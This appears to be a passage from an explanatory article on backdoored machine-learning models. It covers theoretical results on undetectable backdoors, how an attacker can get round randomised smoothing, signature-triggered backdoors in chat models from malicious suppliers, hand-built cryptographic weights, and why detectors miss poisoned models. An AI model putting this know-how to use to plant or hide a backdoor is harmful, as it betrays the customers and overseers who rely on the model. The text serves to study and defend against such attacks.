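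An older defence, randomised smoothing, averages the model's answers over small random changes to the suspect input. The 2022 paper on undetectable backdoors proved that a version of it works if the attacker's change is much smaller than the random changes. An attacker who knows the size of the random changes can get around the defence by using a larger trigger or by corrupting the answers to every input near the suspect one. Querying inputs from across the whole distribution avoids this weakness.

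These techniques do not yet help with chat models, because good answers to prompts are not known to follow a linear or polynomial function of the text. Goldwasser and colleagues describe their work as preliminary evidence that such techniques might one day protect real models.

### From theorem to practice

All the undetectable backdoors in the table require an attacker who controls the finished model or the random numbers used in training. Someone who can only slip poisoned documents into a web crawl controls neither. In 2022, Goldwasser and colleagues suspected that data poisoning would usually fail to produce an undetectable backdoor, because spectral signatures can often reveal the poisoning.

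A malicious supplier does have the necessary control, so the black-box theorem applies directly to its customers' situation. The theorem covers classifiers, but much the same reasoning should apply to a chat model whose backdoor responds only to signed prompts. Customers could not then rule out a backdoor by questioning the model. They could demand proof that the supplier ran the agreed training procedure, and provide the random numbers themselves. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that producing this proof takes considerably more work than the training alone. The proof also gives little protection to customers who depend on the supplier's expertise to design the training.

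The signature and obfuscation results also need someone to build the mechanism deliberately, since nothing in ordinary training favors producing one. Draguns and colleagues (2024), whom Kaneko cites, wrote cryptographic operations directly into a transformer's weights, so building by hand is possible for the type of network behind today's language models. Four much larger models failed to learn a rule about 16 numbers, which suggests that an attacker would struggle to get the same result by training on examples.

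These theorems therefore do not explain why detectors miss ordinary poisoned models. A backdoor is undetectable only if every efficient test misses it, and in many of the measured failures, one detector missed a backdoor that another caught. In one group of film-review backdoors, for example, DBS caught most of those that PICCOLO missed. Such misses leave room for better detectors. Success on poisoned models is also little evidence that a detector can find a deliberately built backdoor. A detector could catch every model in ToxScreen and still not protect the bank from its supplier if it could not recognise a signature check in the weights.
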